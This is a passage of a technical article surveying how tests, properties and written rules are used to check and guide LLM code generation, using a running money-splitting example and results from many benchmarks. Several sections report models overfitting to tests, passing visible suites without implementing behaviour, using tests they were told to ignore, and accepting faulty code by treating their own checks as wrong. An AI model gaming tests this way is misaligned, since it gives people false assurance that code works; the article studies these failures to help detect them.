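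If A had been the only correct program in the sample, all four rules would have passed the acceptance half of the check. E is needed to show that the odd-cent rule might be too strict, and the reorganised version of A is needed to show the same for the rule about the helper.

No test can show whether anyone intended the odd cent to go to the first person. Comparing A with E only raises the question, and someone who knows the contract has to answer it.

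### Scoring rules on single cases

Often nobody has a collection of correct and incorrect programs to check a rule against, but individual outputs can be used instead. Each case pairs an input with an output that is either acceptable (positive) or unacceptable (negative). Lahiri describes a way to get both kinds from an ordinary test suite. The tests are the positive cases, and the rule must accept all of them. Altering their outputs produces the negative cases, and the check counts how many the rule rejects. This needs no implementation, so it can be done before anyone writes the code.

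For T1, the altered outputs might be `[35, 33, 32]`, `[34, 33, 34]` and `[33, 34, 33]`. The one-cent rule rejects `[35, 33, 32]`, and the rule about the total rejects `[34, 33, 34]` because it adds up to 101. Both rules accept `[33, 34, 33]`, and they should, because altering a correct output sometimes produces another correct output. This is why Lahiri reports the fraction of altered outputs a rule rejects and doesn't require it to reject all of them.

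The method can catch errors that experts miss. One specification for finding the common elements of two lists required the result to have no repeats and to contain only elements that appear in both lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The corrected version also requires every common element to appear in the result.

Language models can also write the test cases. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, tried this with Alloy, a language for describing structures such as a university's records. They gave GPT-5 43 requirements in English and asked for three positive and three negative cases for each. Of the 258 cases, 247 (96%) were valid. They then ran suites of different sizes against thousands of wrong specifications that students had submitted. The suites missed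 an average of 38.1% of the wrong specifications with one positive and one negative case per requirement, and 6.4% with five of each.

Those averages exclude requirements for which GPT-5 produced an invalid case (8 of the 43 for the largest suites). Over three runs, 14 invalid cases contradicted the official meaning of the requirement, and nine of them concerned the sentence "A professor cannot teach colleagues". Officially, colleagues are professors who teach a course together, but GPT-5 took the word to mean any other professor, as many students had. If GPT-5 had also written the specification, it might well have made the same mistake, and the specification would then have passed GPT-5's test cases.

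A rule written as a line of Python is easy to check against a case, because you can run it. Specifications in formal logic are harder to check. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had six models write specifications for the 164 short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, using the language of Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove that each specification accepted the known correct outputs, about 756 per problem. Each problem also had ten negative cases, which came from altered copies of the reference implementation. A specification passed if Gemini proved every positive case and no negative one.

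Gemini's own specifications had the highest pass rate, at 28.05%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's had the lowest, at 1.22%. These figures reflect the prover as much as the specifications. When Yang and colleagues wrote specifications by hand and had experts review them, Gemini could prove all the positive cases for only 30.49% of them. A successful proof shows that a specification accepts a case, but a proof may fail because the specification is bad or because the prover is weak.

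The negative cases eliminated none of the specifications that had passed the positive ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications which accept hundreds of correct outputs are usually precise as well, at least for simple problems. They may be right, but the test was lenient, because a specification failed only if Gemini noticed that it accepted a wrong output and could prove it.

### Correct programs that differ from the reference

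In a 2024 project called nl2postcond, Madeline Endres and colleagues used a language model to turn descriptions of whole functions into rules, written as assertions about each function's inputs and output. An assertion had to hold for the reference implementation on the test inputs, and its score was the share of incorrect programs it rejected. Lahiri, a co-author, reports that such assertions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects, including some that Daikon had missed.

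Under this scheme, the reference is the only correct program that a rule has to accept. A rule that describes an incidental detail of the reference, such as who gets the leftover cent, is therefore not penalized. In *SPECGUARDBENCH*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to most earlier benchmarks of this kind, and their own benchmark adds correct programs that differ from the reference.

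SpecGuardBench has 291 tasks from 13 open-source Python projects. In each task, an agent receives one written requirement, the project's code and a reference implementation, but isn't told whether the reference is correct. It has to write checks for the requirement and inputs to run them on. Zhong and colleagues run the checks on the original correct implementation, on a program that violates the requirement, and on at least one other program that satisfies it. They count the agent's work as faithful if the checks reject the program that violates the requirement and accept the other programs.

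To make the programs, Claude Opus 5 split the description of each feature into separate requirements and tried to write a program that broke exactly one of them. Zhong and colleagues kept a program only if it passed the project's own tests, gave a visibly different result from the original on some input, and a second model, GPT-5.6-sol, agreed that the difference was a real violation. The same programs also served as correct alternatives for the requirements they didn't break. For example, a program that breaks only the requirement about error messages still satisfies the one about rounding, so a fair check of rounding has to accept it. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks and confirmed the models' judgements on 98% of them.

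In one task from the astronomy library astropy, a function must raise a `TypeError` if its argument is anything other than `None`, a string or a `Cosmology` object, but the faulty version accepts numbers. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a faithful check that requires the error for every disallowed type and allows any behavior for the three permitted types, because the requirement doesn't cover what happens to them.

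In 11% of the tasks, the requirement itself is about which functions the code calls or where it gets a value. MLflow, for example, documents the default settings it sends to a language model, and these are visible only in the call. A check that resembles T5 can be right here, because it tests a written requirement.

The table gives the results on all 291 tasks, followed by a second experiment on 100 of them.

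| Model | Rejected the violation | Rejected a correct program | Faithful | Faithful on 100 tasks, correct reference | Faithful on 100 tasks, violating reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | 65% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | 52% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | 52% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | 68% | 39% |

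The agents were faithful on 45 to 63% of the tasks, and they rejected a correct program on 15 to 27%. GPT-5.6-sol would have scored well above GLM-5.3 on a benchmark that counted only the violations caught, but it also rejected more correct programs, so the two scored about the same. The bug-finding rates from PBT-Bench can also miss tests that reject correct programs, since a test there had to pass only on the repaired library.

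Better inputs would have prevented only a minority of the failures. Zhong and colleagues replaced the agents' inputs with ones guaranteed to expose the violation. For Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the checks still missed about three quarters of the violations they had missed before. The equivalent for `split` would be a rule that accepts `[35, 33, 33]` even when given the 101-cent case. For GPT-5.6-sol, however, the checks caught about two thirds of the violations they had previously missed.

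In the second experiment, the agents saw the violating program as their reference, and each lost between 19 and 31 percentage points. When one of their own checks failed on that program, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually treated the check as wrong, and often accepted the faulty program. Their detection rates fell from 66% to 33% and from 75% to 44%. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually treated the program as wrong, and detected nearly as many violations as before. But their checks also enforced conditions that weren't in the requirement, and they rejected the correct original, which they had never seen, on 29% and 41% of the tasks.

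These tasks are harder than average because the project's own tests had missed every violation. But the faithful rates may be too high, since a check could reject a correct program that the benchmark doesn't include. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol also helped build the benchmark they were tested on. There is no clear sign that this raised their scores, since GLM-5.3 did as well as either.

### Tests written with the code in view

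The agents in SpecGuardBench were told to follow the requirement but still relied on the code. An obvious remedy is to hide the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, tested this on short Python problems with five models, most of them small. They had each model write ten solutions per problem, discarded the correct ones and any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each problem. The same model then wrote tests from the description alone, the code alone, or both.

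Tests the model wrote from the description alone caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code. When the model could see the code, adding the description raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average, and then removing the code raised it by another 13.2. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to verify its tests afterwards, did not eliminate this difference.

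Tests written from the description alone and tests written with the code also in view both executed more than 95% of the lines on average. Those written with the code in view also often reached the fault. Tests from the description alone tended to run fewer inputs on which the faulty program and the reference differed, yet they caught more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the assertions explain the difference. A model that has just read program B may well try 101 cents and then write `[35, 33, 33]` as the expected result.

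Hiding the code is therefore worthwhile, but even the better method missed three quarters of these faults. The study also used only faulty code, so it can't show whether seeing correct code helps. Konstantinou and colleagues cite partly conflicting earlier work by Huang and colleagues, in which a model detected faults better when it saw faulty code together with the task description. Without the code, the model needs a description to work from. Hiding the code still helped when the researchers made the descriptions deliberately vague, but a project whose only record of intent is its test suite may have no description at all.

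Some programmers have a more basic objection to tests written after the code. In *critiquing tests* (2026), the software developer Mark Seemann asks how to judge "tests we never wrote, and that we never saw fail". In test-driven development, a new test fails until someone writes the code for it, which is some evidence that the test can detect missing behaviour. A test that a model generates from finished code passes immediately, so it provides no such evidence. On this view, generating these tests is a ceremony that makes people feel safe without telling them much.

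A programmer can recover some of the evidence by deliberately breaking the code, watching the test fail and then restoring the code. Seemann doubts that most people are patient enough to do this for every test. As the next-best options, he suggests coverage and mutation testing, which breaks the code automatically, but he finds neither particularly reassuring. One of his readers proposed that models record how they verified each test, so that a program could repeat the steps. Breaking the code shows that a test reacts to changes, but the test's expected value may still be wrong.

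The usual reply to the objection is that such tests still record what the code does now, so people can compare later versions with it. Willison (2025) had described this benefit some months earlier. If a model produces convoluted code that works, Willison has it simplify the code while keeping the tests passing.

Both sides have a point, because they want different things from the tests. Tests recorded from B would fail if a tidied version changed someone's pay. They could not reveal that the pay was already wrong, and if someone corrected it, an agent that took the tests for requirements might undo the correction. A team can reduce that risk by keeping recorded tests in a separate file, with a name that labels them as recorded. Anyone inferring rules from the suite then knows to treat those tests as evidence of what the code does, not of what people wanted.

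### Asking someone who knows

Since the choice between A and E depends on what someone wants, the cheapest way to settle it is to ask. Few people enjoy reviewing formal rules, but most can judge a single example. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder on this idea in 2024. A language model writes many candidate programs and many candidate tests, and the system runs each test on each program. It then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. If $G^+$ is the set of remaining programs that pass a test and $G^-$ the set that fail it, the test's score is

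$$\frac{\min(|G^+|, |G^-|)}{\max(|G^+|, |G^-|)}.$$

A score of 1 means that either answer eliminates half of the programs. For example, with four candidates A, B, C and D, T1 scores 0 because all four pass it, so the answer "yes" would eliminate nothing. A test that requires `[25, 38, 38]` for `split(101, [2, 3, 3])` scores 1 because A and D pass while B and C fail. If the user approves that test, A and D remain, and a second test that requires `[17, 83]` for `split(100, [1, 5])` separates them, so two answers are enough to choose one program from four.

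Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method on 15 programmers, most of them from universities. Each task started from five programs, four faulty ones by GPT-3.5 and a correct reference solution, and participants had to say which, if any, was correct. Without TiCoder, they answered correctly 40% of the time. After judging two proposed tests, they were right 84% of the time and reported less mental effort, without taking significantly longer. In a third version, they had to supply the expected outputs themselves and were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

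Supplying outputs gave people more chances to make mistakes. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 for `[1, 2, 4, 6]` approved it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. After a mistake like this, TiCoder discards every correct program. The unanimous approval is weak evidence that participants could spot errors, since they might have approved a wrong answer just as readily.

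A larger experiment used the reference implementation's output in place of a user's answers. GPT-4-32k's first choice of program was correct on 67.1% of the problems in the MBPP benchmark, rising to 81.6% after one answer and 83.7% after five. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are upper limits for them. The models tested are also long out of date. Current models write more of these simple programs correctly at the first attempt, so answers can improve their results less, but they still have no way to determine an unstated preference about the odd cent.

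TiCoder would handle that preference badly. A payer who doesn't care who gets the odd cent would answer "yes" to `[34, 33, 33]` because that result is acceptable, and TiCoder would then discard E. The third answer TiCoder allows, "undefined", is for inputs outside the precondition, so the payer can't reply that `[33, 33, 34]` is fine too. For a possible convention, it would be better to show the results of A and E side by side and let the user accept both.

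Questions also interrupt people, and asking about every test would soon tire them. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a 2025 survey, recommends a comparison between asking a few targeted questions and having people approve every test. Later work focuses on which questions to ask and when. *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves, which would include a question about the odd cent but not one about where to put the sorting. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) measures whether models ask at all. It gives them ambiguous requirements, and at each turn they must either ask one question or submit their code, which is then run against hidden tests.

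Once someone has said which rule is intended, the answer is worth recording in words as well as in a test. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave five models vague descriptions that each fitted two rules, with example outputs to show which rule applied. The models followed the examples for both rules in only 11 to 66% of pairs of rules, but the two best models never failed when the prompt stated the rule in a sentence.

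## Using tests and rules to constrain a code generator

Liang and colleagues' best models followed a rule more reliably from a sentence than from examples. But a sentence can't run, and a test can, so tests stay useful after the model has written some code. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey by the same group, classify methods by the decision that a test changes. In code generation, a test can act at four points:

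| Point of use | What reaches the model | What the model must still guess |
|---|---|---|
| Example in the prompt | inputs and expected outputs, before it writes anything | the general rule behind them |
| Feedback in a write, run and repair loop | which test failed, and often the expected and actual outputs | the cause, and where else the code is wrong |
| Filter among finished candidates | nothing | everything the request leaves open |
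| Final gate | nothing, unless someone passes the failure on | everything the request leaves open |

The test that `split(101, [2, 3, 3])` returns `[25, 38, 38]` could be used in four ways. In the prompt, it would show the model that the first person doesn't get both leftover cents, but the model could still write program D, which gives them to the largest weights. As feedback on program B, the failure message would also include B's answer, `[27, 37, 37]`, but the model could still write D. As a filter among A, B, C and D, the test would leave A and D, but A would be there only if the model had written it. As a final gate, the test would reject B and leave the team without a program.

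A gate can also easily become feedback by accident. If someone returns each rejected program to the model with the failure message, those messages soon expose most of the gate's tests to the model.

### Examples or properties

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared examples and properties as feedback for code repair. The model had one attempt to repair each program that had failed a public test. In one condition, it saw the input, the expected output and the actual output. In the other, it saw the same failure described as a broken property. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, 28.1% of programs were correct before the repair, compared with 32.0% after example feedback and 36.2% after property feedback.

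For program B, the property message might read, "The first person received 27 cents, but the exact share was 25.25 cents. Every amount must be less than one cent from the exact share." The model then doesn't have to work out the rule from two lists of numbers.

Short counterexamples helped more than long ones. When a bug caused several inputs to fail, He and colleagues gave the model either the one with the fewest tokens (the word fragments a model reads) or the one with the most. On easy problems, the shortest input raised the share of correct programs by 13.2 percentage points and the longest by 9.1. On hard problems, the gains were 4.0 and 2.2 points. Hypothesis already shrinks its counterexamples, so it suits this kind of feedback well.

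The full PGS system has a model write five properties per round, checks the program against them on 64 generated inputs, and returns the shortest counterexample to guide up to five repairs. With Claude Sonnet 4, it raised the share of correct programs on LiveCodeBench from 63.1% to 75.5%. Self-Debug, an older repair method, reached 72.8% with the same number of attempts, so most of the gain did not require properties. On CodeContests, another set of contest problems, the share was 42.1% with no repair, 49.9% with Self-Debug and 55.9% with PGS, so properties contributed almost as much as the repair loop.

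In such a loop, the model will break correct code to satisfy a false property, so PGS discards any property that contradicts a public test. The filter misses false properties that no public test contradicts. With only T1 to T3, it would keep the false rule that the amounts differ by at most one cent, and the loop would then reject program A. Examples are therefore worth keeping even when properties do most of the checking.

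### Which tests to show

Including tests in the prompt raises a model's scores a lot. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five fairly small models 148 hard Python tasks. The models solved 15.5 to 24.4% of them at the first attempt with no tests, 29.1 to 42.6% with about half of the tests, and 37.2 to 54.7% with all of them. A solution had to pass the whole suite to count, so models shown half of the tests also had to pass the hidden half. No tests were hidden when models saw the full suite, so those scores are weak evidence of how the code handles unseen inputs.

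Telling the models not to use the tests made little difference. Phi-4, for example, scored 54.7% with all the tests visible and 56.8% when it was also told not to use them. The only dependable way to stop a model from using a test is to keep the test where the model can't read it.

The tests that find the most faults may not be the best ones to include in a prompt. In another part of their experiment, Liang and colleagues chose three tests for each of 180 tasks, either the three that caught the most faulty programs or the three that caught the fewest. On a separate set of faulty programs, the stronger tests caught 92.3% and the weaker ones 62.0%. But using the stronger tests in the prompt instead of the weaker ones changed the share of correct programs by only −0.6 to +1.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The uncertainty ranges allow for a benefit of up to five points, so the choice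 may matter a little. Still, a team can probably hold back its best fault-finding tests with little effect on the correctness of the generated code.

Mistakes in visible tests do much more harm. When Liang and colleagues put wrong expected outputs in the prompt, the two strongest models' success rates on short function-writing tasks were about 25 to 32 percentage points lower than with correct ones.

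*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) starts from failing tests in a large project and lets its agents see all of them. One agent reads the code and proposes a change, and the system runs the tests. A separate agent then investigates each failure with a debugger and writes a report, which the first agent uses for its next attempt. If no change fully succeeds within ten rounds, TDFlow picks the one that passes the most new tests without breaking an old one.

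TDFlow solved 94.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified when given the benchmark's own human-written tests, and 68.0% when given tests that a model had written from the issue descriptions. It solved 93.3% of the problems for which all the generated tests were valid, meaning that they failed before the real fix and passed after it. Han and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now writing tests, and the gap supports this. However, a bug that is easy to capture in a test may also be easy to fix.

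The 94.3% measures how well the system passes tests it can read. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests for at least 82 of the 500 problems, including the one that requires a function named `get_annotation`. An agent that sees the test can simply use that name. (Han and colleagues also could not run 45 of the 500 problems.)

On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark, TDFlow and several other systems all used GPT-4.1 and received the human-written tests. TDFlow solved 88.8% of the problems it could run. Three general agents solved 48 to 49%, while Agentless, which writes up to 40 changes and uses the tests to pick one, solved 61.0%. Filtering many attempts solved more problems than the general agents' repair loops and cost less, but TDFlow's more structured loop solved the most.

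A large project may have thousands of tests, so an agent needs a list of the ones its change could break. *TDAD* (2026) produces this list from a map of the links between code and tests. Liang and colleagues report that in its experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B on 100 tasks, 6.08% of the previously passing tests broke under ordinary instructions. Telling the agent to follow test-driven development raised this to 9.94%, while adding the list cut it to 1.82%. The share of tasks solved barely changed (31%, 31% and 29%). The share of changes that broke at least one test did not fall in the same way, so the list seems mainly to have reduced the number of tests that each of those changes broke.

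Other trials of test-driven instructions are too small to support firm conclusions. In SWE-Skills-Bench, one set of instructions raised the number of solved tasks from three to four out of 14, and another lowered it from eight to seven out of ten.

### Who may edit the tests

TDFlow's agents cannot change test files, because an agent that can edit the tests can always make them pass. But if a test is wrong, nothing corrects it, and the system keeps trying until it runs out of rounds. Under this policy, an agent working on `split` would have to keep `_rank_remainders` for as long as T5 remained.

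Some systems let the model revise the code and the tests together, so it can fix a bad test. Liang and colleagues point out that a passing result is then ambiguous, because the new test may be a better specification or a weaker one. Someone has to check what changed in the test and why.

A separate testing agent helps only if it is reliable. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes building web applications with one agent that writes code and another that tests it. With the model MiniMax M3, every test-driven strategy beat the version without tests on 20 applications. With Qwen3.5, the tester's wrong verdicts led the coding agent to repair working code and use up the budget before it reached the real defects.

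A sensible compromise is to let the code generator flag a problem with a test but not change the test. Someone who knows the requirement then decides whether the code or the test is wrong.

### Adding a written rule

Examples work best when they agree with what the model would have done anyway. In Liang and colleagues' experiment with pairs of rules, Qwen3.8-27B followed the more natural rule of each pair 81.4% of the time without examples, and the other rule 14.7% of the time. Examples raised these figures to 95.6% and 70.3%. A team that used examples to get the less natural rule would have got the wrong program about three times in ten, whereas stating the rule in a sentence worked every time. The models ran with their reasoning mode off and are much smaller than today's leading ones, which may infer more from examples.

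In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) gave written rules to the model that writes the tests. Each of their main tasks has a short request that leaves out some edge cases, a list of about five rules that includes them, and a hidden test suite. One model writes a program from the request alone. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes tests without seeing the program, and any failures go back for repair. Only the test-writer's prompt changes between conditions.

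One task, `split_money(total_cents, n)`, is `split` with equal weights. Its rules require the amounts to add up to the total and differ by at most one cent, with the extra cents first. Invalid inputs must raise an error. One typical draft divided the cents correctly but returned an empty list instead of raising an error when there was nobody to pay, a case T4 covers.

The table shows the results for eight tasks, with 48 drafts by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, of which 30 had bugs.

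| What the test-writer received | Buggy drafts caught | Programs correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No test-writer | – | 38% |
| The request | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 of 30 | 42% |
| The request, and an instruction to cover edge cases | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| The request and the rules, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 | 100% |

Haeri and Ghelichi then added drafts by Claude Opus 4.8 and gave the edge-case condition a second round of repair. That condition reached 62% for each of the three code-writing models, 38 percentage points below the condition with rules. Doubling the number of tests written from the plain request barely helped. On six other tasks, whose edge cases come from published standards, even eight sets of edge-case tests combined did far worse than tests based on the rules.

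The content of the rules mattered much more than the checklist format. When the test-writer received the same rules as a paragraph, its tests caught 27 of the 30 bugs, and all three misses were on `split_money`. When it had to list the behaviours to test without seeing the rules, its tests caught two. Property-based tests written from the request alone caught 28, but two of the 15 sets of properties also rejected the correct reference program because they required an error for the Roman numeral "IIII".

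The rules also kept buggy code from weakening the tests. In a separate check on 24 buggy drafts, the test-writer with edge-case instructions caught seven when it couldn't see the draft and none when it could. With the rules, it caught all 24 whether or not it saw the draft.

The rules were bound to give some advantage, because they contained information that the hidden suite checked but the request left out. Haeri and Ghelichi reply that the hidden suite covers more than the rules do, and that on four further tasks only 61% of programs were correct with the rules, compared with 25% without them. The advantage disappears when the request is already thorough. On 24 problems from the HumanEval benchmark, tests based on rules caught 13 of 22 buggy programs, and edge-case tests caught 14.

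The size of the advantage is also less stable than the main result suggests. In a repeat of the test-writing through a different service, Sonnet 4.6 caught all 30 bugs without the rules. Still, with the rules, five of the six test-writing models caught more bugs, and the sixth caught the same number.

In the main comparison, the prompt for the model writing the program did not include the rules. Adding them would be the obvious first thing to try, since it takes only a few sentences and might prevent many of these bugs. Tests based on the same rules would still be useful for catching cases where the model did not follow one.

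Someone also has to know the rules, because a model can list the edge cases but can't know what the owner wants to happen in each. When Sonnet 4.6 tried to derive the rules from the requests, it mostly restated the requests, so tests based on its rules caught only 47% of the bugs. When it was prompted to concentrate on errors and boundaries, the tests caught every bug but wrongly rejected 33% of the correct programs. One rule it invented required the Roman-numeral function to reject lower-case letters.

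### Two systems with rules in the loop

*Effective LLM-Driven Code Generation with Pythoness* (Levin, Gwilt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which developers write a description and tests above the first line of a Python function and leave its body empty. The tests can include unit tests and properties, and developers can write a property as code or in English, such as "output of f is always even". When the program first calls the function, Pythoness sends the name, description and tests to a language model, which writes the code. Pythoness then runs the unit tests directly and checks the properties with Hypothesis. It sends failures back for repair until the code passes or the attempts run out, and saves code that passes for later use.

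Levin and colleagues demonstrate the effect of unit tests on one contest problem, which asks for the longest pair of adjacent rising stretches in a list. With only the description, the generated code passed 469 of the 1,111 private tests. With nine unit tests added, the model repaired its code twice, and the final version passed all 1,111. This is only one case, and it did not include properties, which Levin and colleagues expect to help further.

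Pythoness rewrites a function from scratch whenever its specification changes. Rewording the description of `split` could turn program A into program E, and so move the odd cent, unless a test or rule fixed where the cent goes. A developer who relies on regenerated code has to specify every behaviour that must stay the same.

Kiro, a commercial code editor with a built-in agent, starts from written requirements. *Does your code match your spec?*, an undated post by the vendor, uses a traffic-light simulator as an example. One requirement is that two directions must never be green at once. Kiro rewrites this as a property that begins "For any sequence of operations", then turns it into a Hypothesis test. The editor links the test to the requirement so that a developer can see what each test is for.

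If a test fails, the agent can use the shrunken counterexample to repair the code. When the specification may be wrong instead, Kiro asks the developer whether to change the code, the specification or the test. The vendor says this approach finds bugs more effectively than example-based tests, but the post includes no controlled comparison. A model also rewrites the requirement twice before it becomes a test, and either rewrite could change its meaning. A developer who checks only the English property would not notice if the test's input generator never produced the dangerous sequences.

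### The finished rules for `split`

Someone has to settle the open conventions before writing a prompt for `split`. Suppose the payer has seen `[34, 33, 33]` next to `[33, 33, 34]` for three equal payees, and `[17, 83]` next to `[16, 84]` for `split(100, [1, 5])`, and accepts all four. The prompt can then be short:

```text
Write a Python function split(total_cents, weights) that divides
a sum of money among people in proportion to their weights.
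total_cents is a whole number, zero or more. weights is a list of
positive whole numbers, one per person. Return a list in the same order.
```

1. Each person gets a whole number of cents.
2. The amounts add up to exactly total_cents.
3. Each amount is less than one cent away from the exact share.

Any result that follows these rules is acceptable.
If weights is empty, raise a ValueError.
```

The model also sees five examples:

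```python
assert split(100, [1, 1]) == [50, 50]
assert split(0, [1, 2]) == [0, 0]
assert split(100, [1, 3]) == [25, 75]
assert sorted(split(100, [1, 1, 1])) == [33, 33, 34]
with pytest.raises(ValueError):
    split(100, [])
```

The three numbered rules become properties, which run in the repair loop:

```python
@given(total=st.integers(0, 1000),
       weights=st.lists(st.integers(1, 9), min_size=1, max_size=6))
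def test_rules(total, weights):
    shares = split(total, weights)
    assert len(shares) == len(weights)
    assert all(s == int(s) for s in shares)              # rule 1
    assert sum(shares) == total                          # rule 2
    for s, w in zip(shares, weights):                    # rule 3
        assert abs(s * sum(weights) - total * w) < sum(weights)
```

Rule 1 excludes an incorrect result that the earlier property test for `split` allowed. That test would have accepted a dollar split into three payments of 33.333… cents, because Python's floating-point arithmetic rounds their sum to exactly 100.

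The final gate applies the same three rules to inputs that the model never sees:

| Held-out input | What it should expose |
|---|---|
| `split(101, [2, 3, 3])` | programs B and C |
| `split(10, [2, 1, 1])` | program D |
| `split(100, [1] * 9)` | a program with room for only eight people |
| random totals up to a trillion cents, with weights up to a million | a program that loses precision on large numbers |

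The held-out checks use new inputs but add no new requirements. A hidden requirement would repeat the fault in the sympy benchmark problem, where the tests covered two fixes that the description didn't mention.

T2 and T3 stay the same because each has only one right answer. T1 still requires the same three amounts, but in any order. T4 still requires a `ValueError`, but no longer requires the words "no weights".

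T5 checks that `split` calls `_rank_remainders` exactly once. Its assertion is the only one of the original five that is removed entirely. If the model were shown T5, it would have to write a helper with that name even if the code didn't need one. Nearly every correct program would fail T5 if it stayed hidden, because the prompt never mentions the helper.

A program that stored the answers to the five visible examples would pass all of them but fail the property test almost immediately.

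## Finding code that passes the tests but breaks the rules

A program that stores five answers is an extreme case of overfitting to tests, which means passing the visible tests without implementing the general behaviour they are meant to check. Milder cases are harder to spot because the code looks like an honest attempt, and often is one. Researchers in automated program repair dealt with this problem years before coding agents existed. Their tools took a program with a failing test, tried small edits, and accepted any patch (a set of edits) that made the whole suite pass.

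### Patches that deleted the feature

The developers of GenProg, one of these tools, reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the 105. Of two other tools, RSRepair produced correct patches for two of 24 bugs and AE for three of 105.

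Faulty checks caused part of the problem. For 37 of GenProg's 55 bugs, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the test inputs, because some tests checked only that the program had finished without an error code. But most of the patches that did give the right outputs on those inputs were also wrong. 104 of 110 such GenProg patches amounted to deleting functionality, for example by removing a block of code or returning early from a function. The tests still passed if few of them covered the deleted code.

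Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality. It found correct patches for three bugs and test-passing patches for 27, compared with two and 18 for GenProg. GenProg searches partly at random, guided only by how many tests pass, so its deletions don't show an intent to cheat. It produced them because many deletions passed the tests and were easy to find.

When the researchers added tests that caught the wrong patches and ran GenProg again, it found no patches. A better test suite can reject wrong programs, but it can't enable a generator to write a correct one.

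In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting with two independent test suites. They collected 998 faulty versions of short C programs from a beginners' course. The instructor had written one suite from the requirements, and the researchers built the other, mostly with an automatic tool, to run every branch of a correct solution. They gave GenProg only the instructor's tests. Its median successful patch passed all of the instructor's tests and 75% of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was more likely to make it worse than better.

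The students overfitted too, although the grading system showed them only how many tests had passed. Model solutions to these exercises were 13 to 24 lines long, so the 75% figure doesn't generalize to other software. The method of repairing code with one test suite and judging it with another has remained useful for longer than the numbers have.

### Tests written from a bug report

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, applied the method to language models. Bug reports rarely come with a test, so several systems have a model write one from the report and use it to check the fix. The researchers did this for 449 real Python problems, then ran the projects' own hidden tests on the fixes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fixes passed the generated test on 229 problems, but 21.8% of those fixes failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the figure was 33.0%.

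A repair loop made more of the remaining fixes pass the generated tests, but most of the new passes were wrong. Claude had up to 15 rounds to revise the fix or the test for each of the 220 problems where its fix had failed the generated test. This produced 22 more passes, of which 14 (about 64%) failed the hidden tests. Part of the difference from 21.8% is due to selection, because the problems that needed repair were probably harder. Still, the loop gained only five solved problems overall, because one of the eight correct fixes was already right before repair and the loop broke two others that had been right.

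In one of the problems, for example, Django displayed stored JSON data with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The generated test checked one ordinary value, which the repaired code displayed correctly. But if a value couldn't be written as JSON, the new code displayed the placeholder for an empty field, so users would not have seen their data. The hidden test required the code to show such a value as it was.

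When Claude was told only whether the generated test passed, and couldn't see the test or the extra debugging information, it produced 14 passes instead of 22. Eight of the 14 were wrong. These numbers are too small to show whether hiding the test helps, but they show that a model can overfit with very little feedback.

The overall rates may be a little high, since the problems come from SWE-bench Verified, where some hidden tests reject correct fixes. Both models are also old. The difference in test coverage that Ahmed and colleagues found may be a more lasting result. The generated test ran every changed line in the median fix that passed both kinds of test, but less than 80% of them in the median overfitted fix. Anyone can check this without hidden tests, and the lines that no test runs are a good place to start reading.

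### Features that work alone but not together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents much larger jobs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference implementation) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification and a visible test suite that checks one feature at a time. A held-out suite then tests features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. The specification covers combined use, so in principle the held-out tests add no new requirements.

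The main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

$$\text{gap} = \text{visible pass rate} - \text{held-out pass rate}.$$

One generated database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. The agent had written separate code for each feature. Each feature worked alone, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. The gap has to be read alongside the scores, because a program that fails every test also has a gap of zero.

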